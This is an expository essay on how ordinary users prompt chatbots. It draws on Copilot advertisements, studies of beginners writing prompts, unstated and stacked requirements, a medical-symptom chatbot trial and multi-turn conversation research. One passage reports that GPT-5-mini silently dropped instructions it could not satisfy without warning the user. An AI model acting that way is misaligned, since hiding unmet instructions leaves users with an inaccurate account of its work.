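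The biography looks more like a case where the prompt left out needed information. The advertised prompt doesn't say who will read the biography, how long it should be or what it should mention. Di Benedetto complained that Copilot left out his cats, but he could have asked for them. The reindeer prompt may have a similar gap. A photograph often doesn't show the boundary between two gardens, so Copilot had some reason to hedge, and a user could have told it where the boundary was. In the advertisement, though, Copilot simply tells the homeowner to move the reindeer.

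Copilot correctly worked out that going from six servings of the recipe to 14 meant multiplying everything by about 2.3, but it did only a couple of the calculations. When Di Benedetto asked it to calculate every ingredient and put the results in a document, it agreed and then did nothing. In the comments on Slashdot's *Microsoft Made Another Copilot Ad Where Nothing Actually Works* (2025), one reader blamed Di Benedetto's wording and argued that a specific request to scale the recipe from six servings to 14 would have worked. A commenter also reported that Google's Gemini had converted a different recipe perfectly. So the arithmetic probably wasn't too hard for chatbots at the time, but Gemini's success doesn't show that Copilot would have finished the job with a better prompt.

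Blaming the wording of the prompts is also an odd way to defend an advertisement. *Testing Microsoft's Copilot Ads*, a Pixel Envy blog post about the November test, rejects the usual excuses for unreliable AI, which seems right here because Microsoft chose the prompts.

Even one of Microsoft's own demonstrations went wrong. Windows Central's *Baffling Microsoft ad shows Copilot AI incorrectly identifying Windows 11 setting* describes a November 2025 video in which a popular YouTuber asks Copilot to make the text on his screen bigger. Copilot shows him only where to start, so he has to ask where to click next and then what percentage to choose. Copilot recommends 150%, which is already selected, so he ignores it and picks 200%. His follow-up questions were clear and specific, but Copilot either misread the current setting, which was on the screen, or didn't use it.

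### What Microsoft staged

Di Benedetto noticed that the lighting website in the Christmas advertisement belonged to Relecloud, a fictional company that Microsoft uses in case studies. Nicci Trovinger, who runs Windows marketing, confirmed that Microsoft had also created the association's rules and the reindeer picture for the advertisement. But she said Copilot's replies were real answers, given "at a point in time" and shortened to fit.

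Both can be true, because a product whose answers vary between attempts will sometimes answer well, and an advertiser can film that attempt. Trovinger didn't say how many attempts Microsoft made. A viewer who gets a bad answer may reasonably conclude that they asked badly.

After the actor asks Copilot to show how to sync the lights and Copilot offers to walk through it, the film cuts to lights flashing in time with the music. TechRadar's *New Windows 11 'PC you can talk to' ad pushing Copilot* took the cut to mean that Copilot had synced the lights itself, which it couldn't do. If a technology journalist got that impression, other viewers probably did too. NAD judges advertisements by their overall impression, so the literal wording of the request might not have been much of a defence. However, NAD's decision came before this campaign and doesn't cover it.

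### Copilot in 2026

Microsoft has since reorganized Copilot, mostly in ways that bear on NAD's complaint about Business Chat. In August 2026 it began merging its consumer and business Copilot apps (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft starts merging its Copilot consumer and business apps*). The new Copilot announced in September puts chat, coding and the Office apps in one place and adds Autopilot, an always-on agent (Constantin, 2026, *'A new OS for work'*). Having everything together should mean less copying and pasting.

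The shared name was still causing confusion that month, 16 months after NAD's decision. People who opened Copilot from the chat list in Teams, Microsoft's workplace messaging and meeting program, had been getting a "stripped-down version" (Endicott, 2026, *Microsoft will remove the Copilot shortcut from the Teams chat list*). Microsoft planned to remove that shortcut in October.

Microsoft has pulled back a little on Copilot in Windows. Windows Central's *Microsoft disables Windows 11's new "Ask Copilot" Taskbar feature* reports that in August the company suspended a test of a Copilot search box, saying it wanted to take account of feedback. In October, Miranda (2026) reported in *Microsoft recula con la IA en Windows 11 y retira 8 funciones* that Microsoft, which had promised fewer AI features, would also remove several Copilot functions from the Windows file browser.

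Microsoft's advertising still presents Copilot as easy to use. iSpot's *Microsoft Copilot TV Spot, 'Competitive'* (2026) describes an office worker who uses Copilot to improve an Excel analysis and outdoes a colleague. iSpot says the advertisement shows Copilot helping people improve their work "effortlessly", though Microsoft may not have used that word itself.

Merging apps and removing buttons doesn't show whether Copilot has become better at reading a screen. The models behind chatbots have improved a great deal since December 2025, so The Verge's results are a poor guide to how well Copilot would do today. Someone would have to run the same prompts again to find out.

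## The BotDesigner study: how beginners write and test prompts

A prompt that works once may fail the next time, so people need to test it on more than one example. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) had ten people who weren't AI experts write instructions for a chatbot, and found that the participants rarely tested their instructions properly. Much of the later research on how ordinary people write prompts builds on this study.

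### What the ten participants did

Participants had to improve a chatbot that was meant to talk a cook through a recipe. It ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT. For the study, the researchers built a tool called BotDesigner, which needed no programming. Participants could change the chatbot's instructions in plain English, chat with the new version and tag bad replies. They could also test a changed prompt on earlier conversations to see whether it fixed the old mistakes.

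The participants did little systematic testing of this kind. When something in the chat bothered them, they changed a line of the prompt, looked at the next reply, and moved on to whatever bothered them next. This natural approach fixes problems that come up in the chat, but it doesn't reveal those that come up only with a different cook or question.

Participants also drew broad conclusions from single results. Suppose someone adds "offer a substitute if the cook is missing an ingredient", tries it with butter and gets a sensible suggestion. They may conclude that the instruction works, but the chatbot may still do badly with eggs. If the first attempt fails, they may decide that the chatbot can't suggest substitutes at all, when a different wording would have worked.

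People do this with finished chatbots too. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) collected data on how people revise their beliefs about a model after seeing how it handles one question. It found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse than a weaker one on the questions people choose to give it. After seeing a model answer a hard question well, people may trust it with a question that looks easier but that it gets wrong.

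The third habit was expecting the chatbot to take instructions as a person would. Putting sample exchanges in the prompt or repeating an instruction often helped with GPT-3, but participants avoided doing either, even when the interviewer encouraged them. People seldom instruct each other in these ways, and repeating an instruction to someone may well annoy them.

This last habit does less harm now, because companies have trained their models to follow plain instructions given once. Better models don't fix the other two habits, which are about how people test prompts. The study covered only ten people using one tool, so it can show that these habits exist but not how common they are.

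The participants also had a harder job than most chatbot users because they were writing instructions for conversations that other people would have later. But a user who fills in ChatGPT's custom instructions is in much the same position, since they apply to future chats on subjects the user hasn't thought of yet.

### Why errors are hard to anticipate

A beginner can get stuck at several points in writing even a simple-looking instruction like the tenant's warning not to cite laws. The tenant has to know that chatbots invent citations, and then find wording that prevents it. Someone who wants to reuse the warning also has to check that it works on other requests.

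Finding the error in the first place can take a lot of looking. An appendix to *What Prompts Don't Say* works out how many replies someone would have to read. The chance that any one reply reveals a missing requirement is the product of three probabilities: that the requirement is relevant to the request (*r*), that the reply violates it (*v*) and that the reader notices (*n*). To find the problem with probability *s*, the reader needs about this many replies:

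N = log(1 − s) / log(1 − r × v × n)

Suppose a requirement matters in 20% of conversations, the chatbot violates it half the time when it matters, and the reader always notices. A single conversation then has a 10% chance of revealing the problem, and it takes about 29 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding it. If the reader notices only half the violations, it takes about 59. This assumes the conversations are independent, but small variations on one recipe aren't, so the real number may be higher.

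Checking the fix is easier, because the tester already knows what to look for and can write requests that should trigger the error. But one good reply isn't enough. If the chatbot was getting something wrong half the time, a useless fix will appear to work half the time, though it would produce five good replies in a row only about 3% of the time. BotDesigner's earlier conversations were useful for this check, and they could also show whether the new line in the prompt had broken something else.

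Without such checks, people can revise a prompt several times without improving it. In *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) asked 20 people to write prompts that made a language model sort data into categories. The participants worked in a spreadsheet and had no answer key. After four or more rounds of revision, only nine had improved the model's accuracy. Participants could see that the labels had changed but couldn't reliably tell whether they were better.

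Experienced developers also have trouble knowing what to write down. *What Prompts Don't Say* tested requirements taken from existing prompts, including some from Anthropic and Google, and found that models met 65.2% of them almost every time without being told to. Only 14.3% of the requirements dealt with special cases, where models most need instructions. For example, a developer writing instructions for a travel chatbot will more easily think of "be friendly" than of the traveller who needs a visa.

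### The gulfs of execution, evaluation and envisioning

Long before chatbots, in 1988, the design researcher Donald Norman gave names to some of these difficulties when he described two gulfs between people and the things they use. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) explains the gulf of execution as the difficulty of working out how to do what you want, and the gulf of evaluation as the difficulty of interpreting what the system did. Even a door handle involves both, because someone has to work out whether to push or pull and, if the door doesn't move, whether it is locked or they should have pulled instead of pushed.

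Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* that language models narrow the gulf of execution, because the user no longer has to find the right button or menu. But the models may widen the gulf of evaluation, because their output varies and is harder to judge. The paper adds a third gulf, the gulf of envisioning, which conventional software mostly hid. Someone who clicks "bold" already knows they want bold text, but a person asking for a wedding speech may not have decided what they want from it, and no menu prompts them to decide.

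The gulf of envisioning is the distance between a user's initial, vague intention and a prompt that would get a good result. Subramonyam and colleagues use the example of a retirement toast. The prompt "Write a toast for Taylor" will produce a toast, but a better prompt mentions that Taylor is the user's best friend and asks for a heartwarming five-minute speech with a humorous twist and good wishes for the golf course. The user has to do part of the speechwriter's planning before writing that prompt.

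They divide the gulf into three gaps:

- **The capability gap** is not knowing how to turn the goal into a task the model can do. A user who wants two pages cut to one may not have thought about which points matter most.
- **The instruction gap** is not knowing how to put the intention into words that the model will interpret correctly.
- **The intentionality gap** is not having a clear enough idea of a good result to judge the one that comes back.

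The intentionality gap is the most interesting of these because a user can have it without realising. People who write a toast by hand choose the stories and tone as they go, and can compare the draft with what they had in mind. If a chatbot writes it for them in ten seconds, they skip those choices and may accept the toast because it is fluent and has no obvious faults. Asking whether it could be better doesn't help much if they never decided what it was for.

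A user can start with the short prompt and improve the toast from there. Subramonyam and colleagues accept that this is often sensible, since planning takes effort and an adequate toast may be enough. But reading and correcting repeated drafts takes effort too, and they cite research showing that people become attached to the first solution they see. A user who starts from a generic toast may spend 20 minutes polishing the jokes and never think of a more memorable story to tell.

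Subramonyam and colleagues based the framework on cognitive science and an examination of existing tools, rather than on an experiment measuring the size of each gap. The instruction gap has probably shrunk most since 2023, when they wrote that slight changes in wording might produce very different output. A more capable model helps less with the intentionality gap, though it could suggest options and ask which the user prefers. The researchers wanted interfaces to do something similar by asking for missing details such as the audience.

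### How often models guess what a prompt leaves out

The gulf of envisioning wouldn't matter much if models reliably filled in what users forgot. *What Prompts Don't Say*, which appeared at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, tested how reliably they do this on three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining computer code.

The researchers collected possible requirements from existing prompts, from a model's suggestions and from a model's analysis of other models' mistakes. Three people per task then picked the ones they considered important, and the researchers kept 20 for each task. They wrote prompts that each stated ten of the 20, rotating them so that each requirement was stated equally often. A program or another language model checked the replies against all 20. A human checker agreed with 95.6% of a sample of the model's judgments.

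Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which models met it by about 23 percentage points on average, and by as much as 93. But models still met 41.1% of unstated requirements at least 98% of the time, the researchers' strict threshold for counting a requirement as guessed.

| Type of requirement | Share guessed |
|---|---|
| Format | 70.7% |
| Applies to every reply | 53.2% |
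| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| Applies only in some cases | 22.9% |

Most people like a short summary at the start, so post-training has probably taught models to provide one. Models often left out a warning about the weather, which matters only for certain trips at certain times of year. This suggests that users can spend less time on layout when writing a prompt and more on what is unusual about their situation.

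The guesses were also unstable. Success rates for the same unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9 points across prompts, more than twice that for stated requirements. Some of this variation came from conflicting requirements. When the researchers removed those, the standard deviation fell below one point for stated requirements but stayed above seven for unstated ones. A travel chatbot might give safety advice to solo travellers under one prompt and omit it under another, although neither prompt mentioned the subject.

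OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it replies, met about a fifth more unstated requirements than Meta's Llama 3.3. When the prompt didn't ask for replies that were easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce them than the May version. Across all the updates tested, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones.

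These models are now old, and the strongest current ones probably guess more of the requirements, as o3-mini's gain from reasoning suggests. But people and models proposed those requirements with no particular customer in mind, so a thoughtful stranger could have come up with them. A model has a fair chance of guessing that a traveller would want to know about visas, but 41.1% is too high an estimate for private facts such as the date the tenant phoned the landlord.

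### Why stating everything is no simple cure

Writing down every requirement does not ensure that a model will follow them all. When *What Prompts Don't Say* tested this approach, the models neglected some of the requirements. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, tested newer models with up to 20 instructions at once and found a much steeper fall in compliance.

| Model | Instructions | Followed when given one | Followed when given 19 or 20 |
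|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Plausible requirements for one task | About 99% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 | Plausible requirements for one task | About 99% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Picked at random | 96% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Picked at random | 96% | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini | Picked at random | 96% | 20% |

The newer models look worse mainly because the second test was harsher. Anand and Chattaraj combined instructions at random, so one prompt could include both a limit of fewer than 50 words and a minimum of more than 150. In one case, GPT-5-mini received eight instructions, including one to reply in JSON, a strict format for data that other programs read. It replied in JSON, which made four of the other instructions impossible to follow, and gave no warning that it had dropped them. Few people would write that prompt on purpose, but someone who adds a line after every disappointing reply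 could end up with something like it.

Ordinary requirements can conflict less visibly. *What Prompts Don't Say* found that asking for an explanation a beginner could follow made models less likely to describe how the code handled errors. About 11% of pairs of requirements showed a clear conflict of this kind. GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples also fell by 81.3% in prompts with many requirements, even though no other requirement obviously ruled them out.

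A model is less likely to follow every instruction than these averages suggest. If it follows each of seven instructions 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, it follows all seven only 48% of the time. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on up to 12 constraints that a program could check. With seven constraints, the strongest model met all of them less than half the time, and 12 of the models fell below half with three or fewer. The tenant also added seven lines to the prompt, but several of them only supply facts, and a model can use a fact more easily than it can obey a rule about every sentence.

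Users still have good reason to state the requirements they care about. In further tests on health advice and lesson plans, *What Prompts Don't Say* found that models met 59.5% of unstated requirements, compared with 78.5% of stated ones even when the prompt contained 19. But adding a requirement makes models less likely to meet the others, which is a good reason to drop those the model would follow anyway. When a program searched for the best set of requirements to include for Llama 3.3, it left out about half of them, and accuracy rose by 3.8%.

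How the user arranges the instructions may matter as much as how many there are. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) had models write documents with instructions that applied either to a single section, such as writing the history section in German, or to the whole document. With section instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.94 out of 1 and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.88. With whole-document instructions, they scored 0.66 and 0.65, despite having far fewer to follow, and no model scored above 0.85.

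The two kinds of task also differed in that only the first came with an outline, and the small model GPT-5 nano did better on the second. The model that judged many of the replies agreed only moderately well with human readers. Even so, a user with many requests for a report could reasonably try attaching each one to the part it concerns.

Professional programmers now face this problem every day, because many keep files of standing instructions that their coding agents read automatically. For *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh and watched 14 more closely as they built an application. The developers had moved much of their planning into such files but rarely checked whether the files worked. Of those surveyed, 99.1% had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Those who read the code carefully reported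 fewer such bugs, but senior developers didn't reliably understand it better. Latif and colleagues also cite an analysis of 238 instruction files from real projects, which found an average of 10.5 departures from good practice per file. Flaws introduced early were seldom corrected.

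## The Oxford trial: people asking chatbots about symptoms

A developer can test an instruction on old conversations before relying on it, but someone with chest pain will probably ask once and act on the answer. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults said they had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

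People who ask chatbots about symptoms often leave out the most important detail. "I feel dizzy" could come from someone who skipped lunch, or from someone who is also weak down one side of the body and needs an ambulance. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial at Oxford that tested how well people get medical help from chatbots when they decide for themselves what to say.

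### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each scenario also described the patient's life and medical history, including some irrelevant details, so participants had to pick out the relevant ones.

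The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and mostly used a search engine or the National Health Service (NHS) website.

Participants worked through up to two scenarios and could send as many messages as they liked. They then chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had based that choice on. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, even if it also included wrong guesses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios and the same questions directly to the models.

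| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | about 43% |

Chatbot users did worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions, though people often sum up the trial by saying they did no better. Heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* reports that 47% of the control group named a relevant condition, and Bean and colleagues put the control group's odds of doing so at 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The groups didn't differ significantly in choosing a course of action. All of them did better than random guessing, which would be right 20% of the time, but most answers were still wrong.

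The two columns of the table also show different problems. In naming a condition, accuracy fell by at least 60 percentage points when a person was involved, so the models' medical knowledge wasn't the obstacle. In choosing a course of action, it fell by only about 12 points, because the models weren't very good at this on their own. GPT-4o chose correctly 64.7% of the time and Llama 3 only 48.8%. A participant who typed in every detail and followed the advice would still have chosen wrongly more than 40% of the time on average.

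The scoring was strict here because going to the emergency department counted as an error if the doctors had chosen an ambulance. But other studies also find that models are only modestly better than people without medical training at this kind of decision. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies and found accuracy of 57.8–76.0% for language models and 47.3–62.4% for laypeople.

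### Where the information went missing

In conversations with participants, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition 65.7% to 73.2% of the time, depending on the model. With the full scenario, they did so 94.9% of the time, which suggests that they weren't getting important details from participants. Participants named a relevant condition in their final answers only about half as often as the chatbots mentioned one in conversation, so many correct suggestions never made it into those answers.

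The researchers read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to find out what went wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked.

One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. The participant hadn't said where the pain was or how often it came. A doctor would have asked about both, and the answers might have pointed to gallstones. Participants had these details in writing and still left them out, much like the annotators who often failed to pass on a complete written instruction.

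Some participants also limited what the chatbot could tell them. The question "Could this be related to stress?" invites a reply about stress, even if stress has nothing to do with the symptoms. One person deliberately held back a symptom to check the chatbot's suggestions against later, which was clever but gave the chatbot less information at the start.

*Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that user error seemed to cause the mistakes about half the time. If that estimate comes from the 16 conversations, it puts too much blame on the users, because an incomplete first message is normal and a listener can ask for the missing details.

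The chatbots also made mistakes that a fuller prompt might not have prevented. In two conversations, the chatbot began with a correct answer but added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In two others, it focused almost entirely on a single term that wasn't central to the scenario, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot recommended calling both a partial American phone number and Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number. Participants could sometimes recover from such errors. Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, but the participant corrected it and reached the right conclusion.

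Participants also didn't use some of the chatbots' correct suggestions. The chatbots mentioned 2.21 possible conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose barely better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Rebecca Payne, a family doctor who worked on the trial, writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that participants didn't always notice the relevant diagnosis or remember it at the end.

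Since wrong guesses weren't penalized, participants could have roughly doubled their scores by copying down every condition the chatbot mentioned. That would be a poor way to handle a real illness. They needed help telling the suggestions apart, and a follow-up instruction such as "Say which of these is most dangerous and what would rule it out" might have provided it, though the trial didn't test this. Two participants seem to have judged the suggestions on a different basis, and one of them explained their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

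### Two messages about the same headache

Two participants in the trial used the same model, GPT-4o, and played the same patient, a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema with friends. The student has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain, and needs emergency care.

The first participant wrote that they had a terrible headache, that their neck was too stiff to look down and that light hurt their eyes. The description was accurate but left out how quickly the headache had started. A sudden start is a warning sign of bleeding around the brain.

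GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended a dark room, water and painkillers, adding that the user should see a doctor if the symptoms lasted or got worse. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* points out that this advice might kill the patient. GPT-4o could instead have asked when the headache began, or stated its assumption, for example "If this came on gradually, it may be a migraine, but if it was sudden, go to hospital now."

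The second participant said twice that the headache had come on suddenly and called it the worst ever. They also mentioned the stiff neck and sensitivity to light, said they couldn't concentrate and asked what they should do. GPT-4o told them to get medical help immediately because they might have meningitis or a brain haemorrhage.

A rough way to test whether an omission matters is to add the missing fact and try again, which the second participant had more or less done by accident. The result suggests that the missing word mattered. The article that The Star reprinted quotes Andrew Bean as saying that "very small words make very big differences". But the messages also differed in other ways, and each got only one reply, so some of the difference between the replies could be due to chance.

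The first participant left out an important fact, but I don't think that fully excuses GPT-4o, which misused the facts it had. The participant had reported a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Together, these are a well-known warning sign of meningitis, which is also an emergency.

### How simulated patients compared

Bean and colleagues also repeated their trial with simulated users. They gave GPT-4o each scenario, told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, and had it consult the same three chatbots in 300 conversations.

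The simulated patients did much better than the real participants, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right course of action 57.3% of the time. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

The simulations were also poor at showing which scenarios real people found hard, so researchers couldn't simply allow for the higher scores. A model's average score with simulated patients on a scenario only weakly predicted how well real people chose a course of action, and it had no relationship with how well they named the condition. This is a good reason to be cautious about the gains that Richter and colleagues measured with simulated users.

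Scores on medical exam questions were also a poor predictor of how well users would do. The researchers tested the models on 236 licensing exam questions about conditions relevant to the scenarios. The models usually reached the approximate pass mark of 60%, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about a scenario where fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

### Invented illnesses and older models

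The participants were paid £2.25 to read about someone else's symptoms, whereas a person in real pain might try harder or panic. A real patient also knows things that aren't in any scenario, such as exactly where it hurts, but doesn't have the important facts written out in a paragraph. So real patients could leave out either more or less than the participants did.

Low pay may have made people careless, but the control group got the same pay and still named more relevant conditions. The scenarios also covered fairly common illnesses that people can easily look up, and a chatbot might help more with a rare one.

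The age of the models is a bigger problem. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and ChatGPT no longer uses the model they tested. In a New York Times article reprinted by The Star, OpenAI says that newer models are significantly better at health questions and that current ones are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. The company didn't say how often the older model asked, so the current rate may still be low.

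### Newer models and chatbots that ask first

Payne argues in Gavi that studies of newer models show the same problems. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) provide some support for this in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, though they tested models on written cases without a human user. They gave 45 cases to 22 ChatGPT models, and the best was right 74% of the time. Newer models were no better overall, but models that reason before replying had improved at recognising when people could look after themselves.

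A test that got a lot of attention found that ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, underestimated 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) points out that this figure rests on only four emergency cases, each in 16 variations. ChatGPT Health underestimated one of the four cases in their basic versions. Six models answering in free text were right 84.7% of the time when the case included objective data such as test results, but 72.6% when it gave only symptoms, which are usually all that someone at home can offer.

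The best evidence that newer chatbots can narrow the gap comes from having them interview the user. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) offered a Google symptom checker to American users of the Fitbit app, who described their own illnesses. They randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five versions with different instructions. One version behaved much like ordinary Gemini, leaving users to decide what to mention. The other four drew out more information, either by asking the questions doctors usually ask or by choosing their own questions.

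A suggestion list counted as accurate if one of its first five conditions matched the diagnosis the participant reported getting from a health professional. Each of the four interviewing versions was more accurate than the ordinary one, by 27.57% on average. The versions that followed doctors' usual questions got 77.51% right, and those that chose their own questions got 72.07%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

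The fixed questions covered where the symptoms were, when they started, how bad they were, what they felt like, how often they came, what made them better or worse, and any risk factors. The answers would have included the sudden onset of the headache and the location of the gallstone pain. A user could give these answers in the first message without waiting to be asked, and this short list would probably help more than general advice to "give context".

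The result also suggests that a follow-up instruction can make a real difference, since the researchers gave the chatbot versions different instructions. But a simple "ask me questions first" may not work as well as their detailed instructions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which models performed worse when told to ask clarifying questions.

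The accuracy figures have limitations. Only 1,228 of the participants reported a usable diagnosis, and the doctors' evaluation covered 517 of them. The researchers also left out conversations with too little information for any plausible diagnosis. This may have hidden some of the ordinary version's worst failures and made the benefit of interviewing look smaller than it is.

Without such instructions, chatbots still seldom asked clarifying questions. Sayres and colleagues had 130 people discuss their own health questions with ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash and with a version that the researchers had trained to ask for context. The ordinary version asked a clarifying question in its first reply in 8.0% of conversations, and the trained version did so in 87.7%. Participants found the trained version more helpful and better suited to their situation, but they had no clear preference for which to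 use next time. The researchers didn't check whether the answers were right.

A chatbot's questions don't help if people don't notice them. In an earlier round with longer replies, only one of ten participants directly answered the chatbot's questions. Another thought they were "rhetorical questions" to think about.

Google has also tried a chatbot that takes medical histories from real patients at a clinic. Doctors watched the chats and never had to stop one for any of the safety reasons set in advance, but they stepped in to correct or add something in up to six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The result is encouraging for safety under supervision, but the study had no comparison group, and people at home don't have a doctor watching.

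Together these studies suggest that chatbots can now get much more of the necessary information out of people, at least when someone has set them up to ask. They provide much less evidence about whether people make better use of the reply. The SymptomAI study scored the chatbot's list of conditions, whereas the Oxford trial scored what people concluded after reading the chatbot's suggestions. About half of the correct suggestions were missing from those conclusions.

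A large Chinese trial could help answer this. Its registration, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025. According to Veeva's *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, participants first guessed without help, then used either the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine, so the researchers can see whether the chatbot improved people's own conclusions. The results don't seem to have come out yet.

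## The split-instruction experiments: giving a request bit by bit

Many participants in the Oxford trial began with a partial description and added symptoms later. OpenAI has told ChatGPT users that they can work this way, clarifying mid-conversation without starting over. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Philippe Laban and colleagues at Microsoft and Salesforce tested how well this works by giving language models the same instructions either all at once or bit by bit. The models scored 39% lower on average when the instructions came bit by bit. The paper appeared in May 2025 and later won a best paper award at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, according to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation*.

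### Cutting an instruction into pieces

The researchers took complete instructions from existing tests that already had a way of scoring the answers. In one school maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to end up with 60. They split it into five pieces, roughly as follows:

1. How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
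2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

The first piece always gives the overall aim, and the rest can come in any order. A model that has only the first four pieces will probably answer three hours. The fifth piece changes the answer to five hours, because eight snowballs melt every hour and Jay keeps only 12 an hour. A language model proposed the splits, and the researchers reviewed every one by hand, rewording or merging pieces that a user wouldn't plausibly say.

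In most of the tasks, GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had all the pieces and revealed at most one per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation best. If the tested model asked how many snowballs Jay wanted, the simulated user could answer. The conversation ended when the model got the answer right or the pieces ran out. Only the best answer in the conversation counted, so a model could have several attempts at a split instruction but only one attempt at a complete instruction.

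Splitting an instruction also changes its wording and may lose information, which could lower scores by itself. To check this, the researchers put all the pieces in one message as a bulleted list. Scores averaged 95.1% of those for the original instructions, so rewording and lost information explain very little of the drop seen when the pieces came one at a time.

Spreading a task over several turns isn't enough to cause the problem either. The researchers had two models translate a German document two sentences at a time, and neither did noticeably worse than when given the whole document at once. Each new pair of sentences only added to the translation, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes an answer the model may already have given.

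### Average score, aptitude and unreliability

A model can reply differently to the same prompt, so the researchers ran each instruction ten times in each format and scored every run from 0 to 100. They calculated three measures for each instruction and then averaged them over all the instructions:

- The average score is the mean of the ten runs.
- Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the ten scores, or roughly how well the model does in a good run.
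- Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, or the gap between a good run and a bad one.

An answer to the snowball problem scores either 100 or 0. If a model answers correctly in six runs out of ten, a good run scores 100 and a bad run scores 0, so its aptitude and unreliability are both 100. If it answers correctly every time, its aptitude is still 100 but its unreliability is 0.

The paper uses ten imaginary instructions to show how an average can fall from 90 to 60 in different ways:

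| Case | Results over ten runs of each instruction | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | Nine always right, one always wrong | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Split, lower aptitude | Six always right, four always wrong | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Split, lower reliability | Three right 6 times, six right 7 times, one always wrong | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Split, some of both | Three always right, five right 6 times, two always wrong | 60 | 80 | 50 |

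The paper gives the last case an unreliability of 60, but its own definition makes it 50.

Trying again may well work when a model's reliability is lower, but not when its aptitude is lower, because then it fails at the same tasks every time.

When answers are simply right or wrong, these measures can miss large differences in how often a model succeeds. A problem a model solves seven times out of ten has an aptitude and unreliability of 100, and so does one it solves three times out of ten. The average score is the better guide for someone who will ask only once.

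### How far the scores fell

The researchers tested 15 models on 600 instructions in six kinds of task, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The 39% fall is relative, so a score of 90 would drop to about 55. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest average with complete instructions, got these scores:

| Task | Complete instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
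| Python code | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Commands for other software | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| School maths | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Captions for tables | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summaries with citations | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Across all the models, aptitude fell by about 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. With a split instruction, a good run scored about 50 points more than a bad one. So the models could often still do the task, but a user had much less reason to expect a good answer on any one attempt.

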